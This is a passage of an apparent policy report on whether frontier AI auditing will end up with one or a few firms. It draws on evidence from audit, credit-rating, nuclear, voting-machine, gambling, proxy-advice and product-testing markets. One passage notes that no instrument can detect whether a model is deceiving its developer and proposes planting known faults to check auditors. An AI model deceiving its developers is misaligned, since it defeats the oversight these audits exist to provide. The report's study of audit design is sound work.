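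Firms that have already entered are slow to leave. Bresnahan and Reiss (1994), in *Measuring the Importance of Sunk Costs*, followed rural dentists and found that they would stay in markets much too small to attract a new dentist. They infer that dentists sink a lot of money into a practice. Ellison raises a related doubt about the 1991 study, because many of its towns were shrinking and might have had more firms than would have chosen to enter that year.

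No one can convert 800 patients into an equivalent number of AI developers, because losing one patient barely affects a dentist, while an auditor that fails to win one developer out of six misses out on a sixth of the market. Rural dentists also do not try to outspend each other on research, so the towns provide no evidence about quality escalation. The finding most likely to carry over is that the second firm needs the biggest jump in demand and may take years to appear even then.

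### What clients lose when an auditor disappears

Four firms audit most large public companies: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. Gerakos and Syverson (2015), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated what American public companies would lose if only three remained. They treated the firms as different products and used companies' choices of auditor to work out how much each client valued being able to hire each firm. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 helped because it forced its clients to choose a new auditor.

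One study estimates that companies would lose $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion if one of the four large audit firms left the market. American public companies were paying $11 billion a year in audit fees at the time. The estimate covers only the loss of the option to hire that firm. Weaker competition among the remaining three could also raise fees by $470 million to $580 million a year.

The loss is about 13% to 16% of a year's fees. If AI developers spent the hypothetical $600 million a year and valued a fourth auditor as much, losing it would cost them $76 million to $98 million. They would have reason to keep a fourth firm in business if its fixed cost were $60 million, but not if it were $300 million. A second auditor would probably be worth more to them than a fourth, because without it they would have no choice of auditor.

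Gerakos and Syverson also estimated that clients would lose about $2.7 billion if they had to change auditor every ten years, and $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion if they had to change every four. A rotation rule would open contracts to newcomers, which frontier auditing may need. But with only two capable auditors, a developer forced to leave one would have to hire the other, even if it was a poor fit.

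Andersen's collapse also tested whether higher fees attract a new firm. Chicago Booth Review (2014), describing an earlier version of the research, reports that fees rose by 0.15% for each percentage point of an industry's assets that Andersen had audited. Fees would therefore have risen by about 3% in an industry where Andersen had audited a fifth of the assets. The increase lasted until at least 2010, but no smaller firm, or combination of smaller firms, grew enough to compete with the Big Four for multinational clients. An extra 3% is probably only a weak incentive to build offices around the world.

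These estimates measure only what matters to the companies that hire auditors, and investors might lose more or less than those companies from an auditor's exit. They also assume that markets would continue to work normally with three large firms. Leaving out the effects on people other than clients is a more serious problem for frontier AI, because the people who would suffer most from a bad audit are mostly not the clients.

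More recent evidence suggests that the four large firms do not compete away their profits. *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market* (Kitto, 2025) used confidential data on the share of their standard rates that auditors collected. Under strong competition, unusually high profits should disappear quickly, but Kitto found that they persisted. According to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, the data covered the four firms' audits of American public companies from 2008 to 2016. Audits with more persistent profits took fewer hours but were of higher quality. This counts against the view that weak competition must produce bad audits, though a comparison among four large firms cannot show how a monopoly would behave.

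Smaller auditors have sometimes attracted larger clients by merging. Kitto (2019), in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency and Audit Market Competition*, found that clients switching to newly merged firms were significantly larger than those that switched before the merger. Where the merging firms worked in the same local market, audits also took fewer hours with no loss of quality. A merger between, say, a biology specialist and a cyber specialist would reduce the number of AI auditors but might create a second firm able to lead a full audit.

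New firms can also enter a market when the leading firms are busy elsewhere. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed the auditing of American public companies, nonprofit organisations became less likely to use the auditors that depended most on public-company work. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* finds that concentration in nonprofit auditing fell by more than half within five years and that the number of suppliers rose by 26%. Similarly, if work for Anthropic occupies most of Faculty's best people, other developers may have to hire auditors they would otherwise have ranked lower. However, the nonprofit market had far more clients than frontier AI auditing does, and local accounting firms could already do most of the work.

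### Whether rivals will share an auditor

In 1989 the firms that audited Coca-Cola and PepsiCo merged to form Ernst & Young. The new firm gave up PepsiCo, apparently because Coca-Cola asked it to. If AI developers also objected to sharing an auditor with a competitor, one auditor could not serve all six, however low its costs.

In his dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, Daniel Aobdia looked for this reluctance across American industries. Companies might use different auditors for many reasons, so he studied what happened when mergers between large auditors, and then Andersen's collapse, disrupted existing arrangements from outside. He found that rivals tended to avoid sharing an auditor, especially in concentrated industries where competitors could easily move into one another's business, and among secretive manufacturers. He also found some evidence that auditors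 charged more to clients that worried about leaks.

The worry seems to have had a basis. Aobdia found that companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than companies with different auditors. Andersen's collapse broke this link between its clients, which makes it harder to argue that similar companies had simply chosen the same auditor. Patent citations suggest that technical ideas may also have spread between clients. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found significant operating gains at companies after they hired an auditor that a competitor had just dismissed.

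Frontier AI companies would be expected to avoid sharing an auditor, because there are few of them, they compete for the same customers, and a training method is worth a great deal to a rival. An embedded evaluator also sees far more than an accountant does. But Aobdia found weak evidence that companies worry less about sharing an auditor when their headquarters are in the same state, where employees who change jobs carry information between them anyway. Five of the six signatories of the White House accord have their headquarters in California.

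Later research suggests that companies object more to sharing an audit partner (the individual in charge of the audit) with a rival than to sharing an audit firm. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, by Kang, Lennox and Pandey, found that rivals were less likely to use the same partner when leaks would be damaging, but that this concern did not stop them from using the same office. Where companies were not worried about leaks, sharing a partner was linked with lower fees and fewer accounting errors, so a specialist who knows the industry is valuable to clients.

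Zhao (2021) tested this by studying American states that adopted a doctrine limiting employees' freedom to move to a rival, which should make companies more anxious about other ways their secrets could leak. On average, rivals were no less likely to share an audit office after the change. With Aobdia's results, this makes it hard to argue that secrecy rules out a single firm, which may only need to keep its teams apart.

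Separate teams would change the costs, though. In the earlier example of a natural monopoly, a second firm raised the cost of ten audits from $20 million to $30 million. Suppose half of each firm's $10 million fixed cost pays for a team of specialists, and each of the ten clients insists on its own team. The ten audits would then cost $65 million with one firm and $70 million with two, so a second firm would add 8% to the total instead of 50%. Secrecy could therefore help a second auditor even if no developer refused to share an auditor, because it would remove most of the first auditor's cost advantage.

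METR has studied both Anthropic and OpenAI, so these two fierce competitors accept a shared evaluator for some jobs. But they have not yet let one outside team follow training inside both companies. If each of the six developers insisted on an auditor with no other clients, there would have to be six audit firms. In the earlier example with steady margins, one client was not enough to support an auditor, so fees would have to rise or audits shrink.

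### Whether competition makes inspectors lenient

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, tested whether competition makes inspectors more lenient when customers want to pass. They analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted the price of a test, which limited garages' ability to compete by charging less.

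The researchers could not assign competitors to garages at random. Places with many garages may have had different cars or drivers, and statistical controls can reduce the effect of such differences but not remove it entirely. But the customers' behaviour supports the same explanation, because it shows that strict garages risked losing business. Sweden ended a state monopoly on car inspections in 2010, and *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) found that inspectors there were also more lenient where they faced more competition.

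An emissions test is close to a worst case for competition between inspectors. The driver gains nothing from an accurate result, other people breathe the fumes, and nobody chooses a used car because of the reputation of the garage that tested it. An AI developer is in much the same position if it only needs to meet the accord's hiring deadline, but not if it has to convince an insurer. In both cases the developer has more power over its auditor than a driver has over a garage, because a garage has thousands of customers and a frontier auditor has at most six.

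Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because professional investors read them and three agencies do most of the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied corporate ratings from the mid-1990s to 2006, as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings in industries where competition increased a lot and where it increased little. With more competition, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

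Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the cause. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they argue that Fitch had a larger share in industries where ratings differed for reasons unrelated to competition. Once they allowed for this, the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared. Becker and Milbourn's result therefore suggests that a third firm can make the first two worse, but it falls well short of proving it.

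It may also matter who pays the new firm. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating them too. Egan-Jones had to be accurate to win subscribers, while Fitch, which like its rivals was paid by the companies it rated, could win business by pleasing them. Among AI auditors, the closest equivalents to Egan-Jones are evaluators funded by donations, such as METR. Their reports might make a paid auditor more careful even if the evaluators never took a client from it.

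In a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Ho (2018) compared local markets for auditing company accounts and found that audits were best where competition was moderate. Ho attributes this to a small group of good firms that still have to compete but keep enough profit to have something to lose, much as the bribery models predict. Two or three frontier auditors would also be a small group, but Ho's auditors had many more clients to choose from.

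### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed an audit market, whereas the previous studies observed markets as they were. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, and had many to choose from. The experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, lasted two years and included 473 factories.

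About half the factories, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things together. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff unconnected to the auditors measured pollution again at some of the factories, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

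Under the old system, auditors often filed false reports. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

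The researchers did not replace the auditors or reduce their number. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that several auditors must end up competing to be lenient. In Gujarat, they largely stopped doing so when factories could no longer choose and pay them. The regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

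Because the changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Without the repeat measurements, random assignment might have produced honest auditors or merely lazy ones. The factories' response also depended on a regulator that could punish them. In a separate experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same team had Gujarat's regulator inspect some factories about twice as often, but this did little to reduce pollution. Inspectors were already good at finding the worst offenders, and the extra visits went to factories chosen at random. The White House accord has no penalties, so a truthful report on an AI developer might have less effect than one on a factory did.

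The Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy in frontier AI. A developer would have to give an auditor it had not chosen access to systems it may not show even to most of its own staff. With six clients, random assignment could give one auditor four and another none, so a scheme would need rules to share out the work. There is also no central pool yet to pay the auditors.

Checking the auditors would be harder still. In Gujarat, someone could put a probe in the chimney a second time and compare the two readings. No instrument can measure whether a model is deceiving its developer, and the model may have changed by the time a second team arrives. Planting known faults in a model, as someone suggested on LessWrong, would give the checkers a known answer to compare with the auditor's findings. They would still need a second group able to do the audit, inside a government or at a rival firm, and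 that group might not exist in a market with only one capable auditor.

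## Industries audited by one or two firms

Some industries have had only one or two main auditors for decades. One organisation evaluates each American nuclear operator on behalf of the others, and two laboratories test voting machines to federal standards. Two firms dominate the testing of gambling machines, and another two dominate advising large investors on how to vote their shares. These four industries help explain what keeps rivals out of a concentrated auditing market, though they are not evidence of how often auditing becomes concentrated.

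### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down that year. INPO is a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants and grades them from 1 (the best) to 5. Its 22 members include every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO reports that it has about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million. Most of that comes from dues, so the average member pays up to $5 million a year.

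The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the only peer evaluator of US nuclear plant operators, but the operators also have other inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks that plants obey the law. INPO judges them against standards that it writes with the industry, which often go further than the law requires.

No law requires operators to join INPO, but insurance makes it very hard to leave. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. Nearly all of this insurance comes from one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil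 industry and found that NEIL charged less to plants with better INPO grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had left.

Operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor it owns, wherever the accident happened. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. If a lenient rival to INPO appeared, its clients might benefit from easier inspections, but all the other operators would share the risk.

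Nobody seems to have tried to compete with INPO, so the cost is a guess, but it would probably be well below $110 million a year. As of 2010, INPO sent a team of about 20 to each of 66 sites every two years, and an inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and writing up. Even if the whole team worked full-time throughout, inspections would have taken only about 70 to 80 person-years annually, and INPO had about 400 employees. A rival could leave out much of INPO's other work, such as accrediting training and monitoring plants between visits.

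A rival would find INPO's inspectors harder to copy. INPO borrowed a third of each team from other operators for a single visit, and another third for 18 to 24 months. In 2025 it expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments. A rival working for one operator would have to persuade other operators to lend experts to it as well as to INPO.

Trust therefore explains this monopoly better than cost or law. Operators and their insurer, NEIL, trust INPO's grades, and NEIL requires INPO membership, which makes membership close to a private licence. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power and admires INPO's inspectors, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

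INPO has sometimes been very strict with nuclear operators, even though they fund it and it is their only evaluator of this kind. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO kept pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Philadelphia Electric could not switch to a more lenient evaluator, and the other operators had good reason to support INPO.

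One famous case can't show that INPO is always strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused it of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether industry funding compromises it. Outsiders can hardly judge these criticisms, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended such plans by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If the NRC inspects less, INPO's rigour will matter more, because INPO is the only other body that grades every plant.

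### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created a federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission, and required it to accredit private laboratories to test voting systems. Only two laboratories, Pro V&V and SLI Compliance, now hold this accreditation, according to the commission's *Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTL)* (2025). They have very few clients. The commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026), with entries up to November, lists eight systems from six manufacturers, with four systems at each laboratory.

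Voting system manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory that tests their system. The Election Assistance Commission's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?* explains that the commission has no legal way to do this for them, because it may not collect their money to pay for testing. Federal certification is voluntary, but states can choose to rely on it, and a manufacturer that wants to sell in those states has little choice but to get certified.

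This arrangement seems to invite auditor shopping, but the commission has a rule that limits the practice. In 2007 it halted certification of a Sequoia system because the company had contracted with two laboratories, iBeta and SysTest (Route Fifty, *EAC halts certification of e-voting system*, 2007). A manufacturer that must stay with one laboratory can't choose the more favorable of two results, but the rule also prevents a second laboratory from catching the first one's mistakes. A manufacturer can still use different laboratories for different versions. The largest client on the current list, Election Systems & Software, has two versions at Pro V&V and another at SLI.

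To enter the market, a laboratory must pass an assessment by a programme of NIST, the federal standards agency, and then win a vote of the Election Assistance Commission. The programme assesses it again after a year and every two years after that, according to the commission's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). There seems to be no public estimate of what this costs. Five laboratories that applied in 2005 and 2006 waited between 11 and 21 months for NIST's recommendation, according to the dates in its *Voting System Testing Labs That Have Applied to NVLAP* (2010). A laboratory with no other business would have had to pay its specialists during the wait.

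All five labs were eventually accredited, but only SysTest remains. An older Election Assistance Commission list gives the accreditations of the other four, InfoGard, iBeta, CIBER and Wyle (by then part of NTS), as expired. iBeta's finance chief, Wing (2010), gave the commission about two weeks' notice. The commission suspended SysTest for four months in 2008 and 2009, and it is now SLI, a division of Gaming Laboratories International, which tests gambling machines. Another lab, Pro V&V, was accredited in 2015 (Election Assistance Commission, 2023).

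Legal privilege can't be the main reason there are so few laboratories, since four firms obtained the licence and then gave it up or let it lapse. Cost is a better explanation. A third laboratory with an equal share of the current work would have fewer than three systems to test, but would need the same accreditation and much the same expertise as one that tests eight. SLI can also share some of its costs with its parent's gambling work. The cost explanation is an inference, because firms drop a line of business for many reasons and these laboratories' profits are not public.

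### Gambling machines

SLI's parent, usually known as GLI, has a much larger market. It employs over 1,500 people and serves more than 710 jurisdictions, according to the investment firm CVC, which bought a stake in it in 2026. Its main rival, BMM Testlabs, has more than 700 employees. Around 2019, BMM director Frank Fahrenkopf said in an interview published by the company that the two firms certified more than 80% of all gambling products. That figure may be too high, since BMM benefits from appearing important.

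Regulators require testing in most of the legal gambling market. A manufacturer can't sell a slot machine until the local regulator has approved it, and regulators mostly rely on a laboratory's recommendation. Manufacturers pay for the tests. Slot machine manufacturers and online casinos together far outnumber makers of voting machines, so a shortage of clients can't explain why two firms do most of the testing.

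The number of regulators explains more. In the United States, many states and more than 300 tribal jurisdictions decide separately which laboratories to accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a new machine costs $100,000 however many places it will be sold in, and that GLI is approved by all 300 regulators and a rival by 290. A manufacturer that hires the rival but wants to sell everywhere must still pay GLI $100,000 to reach the last ten, so the rival's fee is an extra expense. In reality, a second test would probably cost less than the first, and some manufacturers would do without the last ten jurisdictions, but the rival would still be at a large disadvantage.

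BMM's chief executive, Martin Storm, said in the same interview that GLI won the vast majority of North American business because only GLI could cover every jurisdiction. He also accused GLI of offering regulators free tools and services in return for exclusivity, and blamed its market position for high prices, slow work and faulty products. Storm was complaining about a competitor, and his evidence on quality was thin. His account of why coverage matters is more convincing, because BMM spent so long trying to get that coverage itself.

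In 2025, BMM gained access to the whole American market for Class III gaming, the legal category that includes slot machines. The company called this "nearly 25 years and US$20 million in the making", according to GGRAsia's *BMM Testlabs says it secured ‘full access’ to Class III segment* (2025). That is about $800,000 a year, very little for a firm of that size, so a lack of money evidently did not hold BMM back. A complete newcomer would also have to pay for laboratories and staff, which BMM already had.

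Legal privilege is therefore the best explanation, although no single law gives GLI and BMM the market. Hundreds of regulators each made a sensible local decision to use laboratories they knew, and together those decisions protected the established firms. Nevada gaming agents, for example, investigated GLI and BMM at length before the state gave them its testing work, according to CasinoVendors' *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears*. When North Carolina needed laboratories for sports betting in 2024, a committee recommended the same two, but other firms could still apply.

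Regulators can also approve more firms. Illinois once relied on GLI alone, but the Illinois Gaming Board's *Independent Testing Laboratories* now lists three licensed firms, the third being Eclipse Compliance Testing. In Britain, where one national regulator approves laboratories, the Gambling Commission's *Approved Test Houses* (2026) includes eCOGRA and Gaming Associates as well as the two leaders. iGaming Capital's *Malta’s competition regulator clears CVC’s acquisition of Gaming Labs International* reports that Malta's competition authority recently concluded that GLI would still face strong competitive pressure under CVC's ownership. The American market looks more concentrated than the British and Maltese markets, as one would expect if separate approvals are the obstacle to entry.

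### Proxy advice

A pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies, and every year each company asks its shareholders to vote on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Few funds can study all of these proposals, so many pay a proxy adviser to research them, recommend how to vote and help cast the votes. Ballotpedia News cites a Congressional Research Service estimate from September 2025 that two advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market.

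Proxy advice differs from an audit. Shareholders pay for it, though nobody has to buy it, and the company being assessed can't choose the adviser or replace one whose assessment it dislikes. The adviser relies mainly on public information and recommends how to vote instead of verifying the company's claims.

Only two proxy advisers have become large, even though a new one needs neither a licence nor a company's permission to examine it. Cost is probably the main reason. Once an adviser has studied a company's pay plan, it can sell the same research to every fund that owns the shares. A newcomer with a tenth of the clients would have to do nearly as much research, much of it in the few months when most companies hold their annual meetings. No reliable public figure exists for what it would have to spend. Funds must also need to trust their adviser, since they have to answer for their votes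 if the advice is bad. But if only cost mattered, one adviser would be enough, so some investors presumably value having a choice.

Their dominance has made both firms a political target. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Labor to increase oversight of them. He objected to their market share, their German and Canadian owners, and what he called political agendas on matters such as diversity and the environment (Hosken, Schindler and Jean-Louis 2025). Several state attorneys general and a Texas law have added to the pressure. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that proxy advice is not "solicitation" under securities law, which limited the SEC's power to regulate it.

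The two firms responded by changing what they sell. Glass Lewis will drop its standard voting policy in 2027 and help each client follow its own policy, according to Skadden's *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2025). It also decided to register with the SEC as an investment adviser, as ISS had done. ISS now offers research without recommendations, and no longer generally supports shareholder proposals on diversity. In January, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *President Trump’s Executive Order on Proxy Advisors* (2026) predicted that there would be legal challenges and that the largest effects would take longer than one voting season.

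None of these measures creates a third adviser, but they may unintentionally make entry a little easier. If every fund wants advice that fits its own policy, an adviser has to do more work for each client, and having many clients becomes less of an advantage. New reporting duties could make entry harder, because ISS and Glass Lewis can spread legal costs over far more business than a newcomer can.

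### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Clients | Main auditors | Who pays | Compulsory? | Cost of entry | Likeliest reason for so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 22 members | 1 | Operators, through dues | Not by law, but insurance nearly requires it | Unknown, probably well below $110 million a year | Trust, which the insurer's rule reinforces |
| Voting machines | 6 manufacturers with systems in the queue | 2 | Manufacturers | Only where a state relies on it | No public price; 11 to 21 months' wait for the first five | Cost, given so little work |
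| Gambling machines | Many manufacturers and online casinos | 2, plus smaller rivals | Manufacturers | Yes, in most legal markets | For BMM's US approvals, $20 million and nearly 25 years | Legal privilege from many regulators |
| Proxy advice | Many investors | 2 | Investors | No | Unknown | Cost, and some trust |
| Frontier AI | 6 signatories of the accord | 5 embedded evaluators so far | Developers or donors, where known | No, a voluntary pledge | Unclear; often a year or more of smaller jobs | Not yet settled |

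Voting machines are the closest match to frontier AI by number of clients, and their six manufacturers support two testing laboratories. So a market with six clients doesn't have to end up with one auditor. AI developers can also pay far more than voting machine manufacturers, although auditing a whole company costs more than testing one product. But having several auditors early on doesn't guarantee lasting competition. The voting machine market looked competitive in 2008, when it had five laboratories, and most of them later left. The five evaluators working inside two AI developers could dwindle in the same way.

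AI developers have much less reason than nuclear operators to care how well their competitors are audited. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of one another's accidents, so OpenAI would owe nothing if Google's model caused a disaster. A disaster might bring strict regulation for everyone, much as the Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to give up nuclear power, and the developers' willingness to sign a joint accord suggests that they see this risk. But they also compete for customers and could gain from a competitor's disgrace, whereas American nuclear operators compete only in some places. An insurance pool that made AI developers pay for one another's accidents would bring them closer to the nuclear model, and would probably lead them to a single evaluator that they all controlled.

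Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to copying INPO. Its inspectors include employees of other operators, and it announces every site's grade to all the chief executives in private. The equivalent in AI would be Anthropic's engineers inspecting OpenAI's training runs. The oil spill commission saw a milder version of this problem in drilling, where companies use varied technology and guard it from competitors. AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear operators in this respect. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, but one that would protect trade secrets, and it noted that companies would want assurance that working together on safety would not break antitrust law.

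INPO also keeps its reports from the public, which works because the most important readers are operators and their insurer. A frontier AI audit has to convince governments, business customers and other outsiders, who would not see confidential reports. A similar body for AI might make developers safer without giving outsiders a reason to believe they are.

Technology changes much more slowly in the industries with testing laboratories than in AI. One of the eight voting systems on the current federal list is applying for certification to a standard from 2005. Standards that last that long let a laboratory use the same procedures for years, and its experience stays useful. In AI auditing, each generation of models needs new tests, so an established auditor's old tools are soon of little use, which might help newcomers.

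Start-ups with new reactor designs are already testing INPO's monopoly. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, and many of these companies want to build small ones of unfamiliar design. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The others may follow once they need insurance. If they don't, they will need another way to reassure insurers, and a second evaluator might find its first clients among them.

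Voting and gambling laboratories also do a simpler job than an AI auditor. They compare one version of a product with a written specification, and the result holds until the manufacturer changes the product. An AI auditor has to judge the company as well. INPO's inspections of plants and their managers are closer to this, and they depend on judgement that is hard to write into a standard. Proxy advisers also judge companies, but from outside. An AI rating firm could do the same and sell its opinions to investors or insurers without developers' permission. It could not check anything that developers keep private, so it would add to audits but not replace them.

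Frontier AI auditing could come to resemble gambling machine testing if many governments each kept a separate list of approved auditors, even if the technology and the way developers treat one another stayed the same. Developers sell the same models in many countries, so they would prefer an auditor whose report was valid in all of them. The first firm to collect every approval could then keep most of the business for years, even if its rivals were cheaper and just as good. Governments could prevent this by accepting one another's approvals, so that an auditor approved by one could work for clients everywhere.

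## Industries in which a sole auditor gained competitors

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) once tested most American electrical products, the Joint Commission inspected most hospitals, and A.M. Best rated nearly every large insurer. All three had little competition for decades and then gained rivals. Their histories are the most direct evidence of what brings a second auditor into a profitable field and how long the first can keep its lead afterwards.

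### Product safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, wrote its first rules on electrical equipment in the early 1970s. It accepted equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and named UL and Factory Mutual as examples. OSHA published a procedure for recognising other laboratories in 1973 but never used it. In 1984 it conceded that it had created a duopoly, and perhaps a monopoly, since some kinds of equipment were tested by only one of the two.

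Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story from the side of MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore. MET first applied for recognition in 1974 and sued OSHA in 1982. OSHA settled, promising new rules by March 1984, but missed that date. MET sued again in 1987, and an irritated judge gave OSHA 120 days.

OSHA's new rule (Federal Register, 1988) removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions. Any laboratory could now apply if it was able to test the product, controlled the use of its mark, was independent of manufacturers, and had fair procedures for reports and complaints. A laboratory could apply for a single type of product, so a newcomer did not have to match UL's whole range.

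OSHA (2002) dates MET's recognition to 16 May 1989, 13 months after the rule and 15 years after MET first applied. ETL, UL's main American competitor, also won recognition in 1989, according to Intertek's *30-Year Anniversary of NRTL Recognition*. MET's certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992. But in 1995 UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% of the market for components. There seems to be no comparable figure from before 1988, so it is unclear how much share UL had lost. The benefits to manufacturers were clearer, since they could compare quotes, paid less and waited less.

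UL also kept a legal advantage after the market officially opened. OSHA recognised UL temporarily for five years, then let that recognition continue until it granted ordinary recognition in June 1995. In the meantime, MET needed OSHA's permission to use each new test standard, which could take months or years, while UL could use new standards immediately. Courts had held that manufacturers should follow the latest standards, so the delays gave MET's customers a reason to return to UL.

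MET sued a third time in 1994, and the judge ordered OSHA to finish its review of UL. OSHA's lead auditor had found that some of UL's programmes seemed to go beyond what the rules allowed. OSHA responded by reinterpreting the rules to allow everyone to do most of what UL was doing.

By 2019, OSHA recognised 19 organisations. The two early challengers, ETL and MET, now belong to Intertek and Eurofins, both large international testing companies. UL remains a major laboratory, but no recent figure for its market share seems to be public.

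### Hospitals

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its standards. A hospital can prove that it does through a state inspection or through accreditation by an approved private body. From 1965, the law guaranteed the Joint Commission's approval, so it did not have to apply to the agency that runs Medicare, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). According to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*, it accredited 88% of the nation's hospitals in 2008.

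Congress removed the guarantee on 15 July 2008, overriding President Bush's veto. According to CMS, the Joint Commission then had 24 months to win approval through the ordinary process, which it did. Eleven weeks after the vote, CMS approved DNV Healthcare, the first new hospital accreditor in more than 30 years and part of a Norwegian group best known for inspecting ships.

DNV chose to enter well before Congress acted, so the dates do not support crediting the statute with its entry. *SDS Accreditation Update* reports that DNV had worked towards approval for three years and had already accredited 27 hospitals. The approval procedure also predated the statute, since a smaller rival had held CMS approval since 2000. The statute instead made the Joint Commission follow the same procedure as everyone else.

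DNV grew slowly. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the Joint Commission had 2,922 of 3,509 hospital accreditations in fiscal 2021, or 83%. DNV had 392, or 11%, and two smaller bodies had the rest. The Joint Commission's share was 88% thirteen years earlier, but that figure may be a share of all Medicare hospitals, including those that states inspect. On that basis, its 2021 share was 68% of 4,272 hospitals. Its share therefore fell by between 5 and 20 percentage points.

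Newer business was more evenly divided. PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress* lists 286 hospitals for DNV in fiscal 2019, so DNV added 106 in the next two years, while the Joint Commission added 31. In fiscal 2021, DNV inspected 42 hospitals for the first time and the Joint Commission inspected 35.

The Joint Commission's record in home health care suggests that its long head start was important to its dominance of hospital accreditation. CMS approved CHAP to accredit home health agencies in 1992, the Joint Commission in 1993 and ACHC in 2006. By 2021 the Joint Commission had 37% of these accreditations, ACHC 33% and CHAP 30%. The Joint Commission was well known and had the same regulator as in hospitals, but it did not dominate a field where it started at about the same time as a rival, and ACHC nearly matched its share despite starting 13 years later. Home health agencies are different clients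 from hospitals, so the comparison isn't exact.

The Joint Commission is still the leading hospital accreditor. Big Island Now's *Kona Community Hospital earns accreditation from country’s largest healthcare accreditor* (October 2026) refers to it in the title. In 2020, CMS renewed the Joint Commission's approval for only two years. PSQH attributes the short renewal mainly to pressure over the Joint Commission's performance, but CMS says it shortened approvals generally during the pandemic.

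### Insurer ratings

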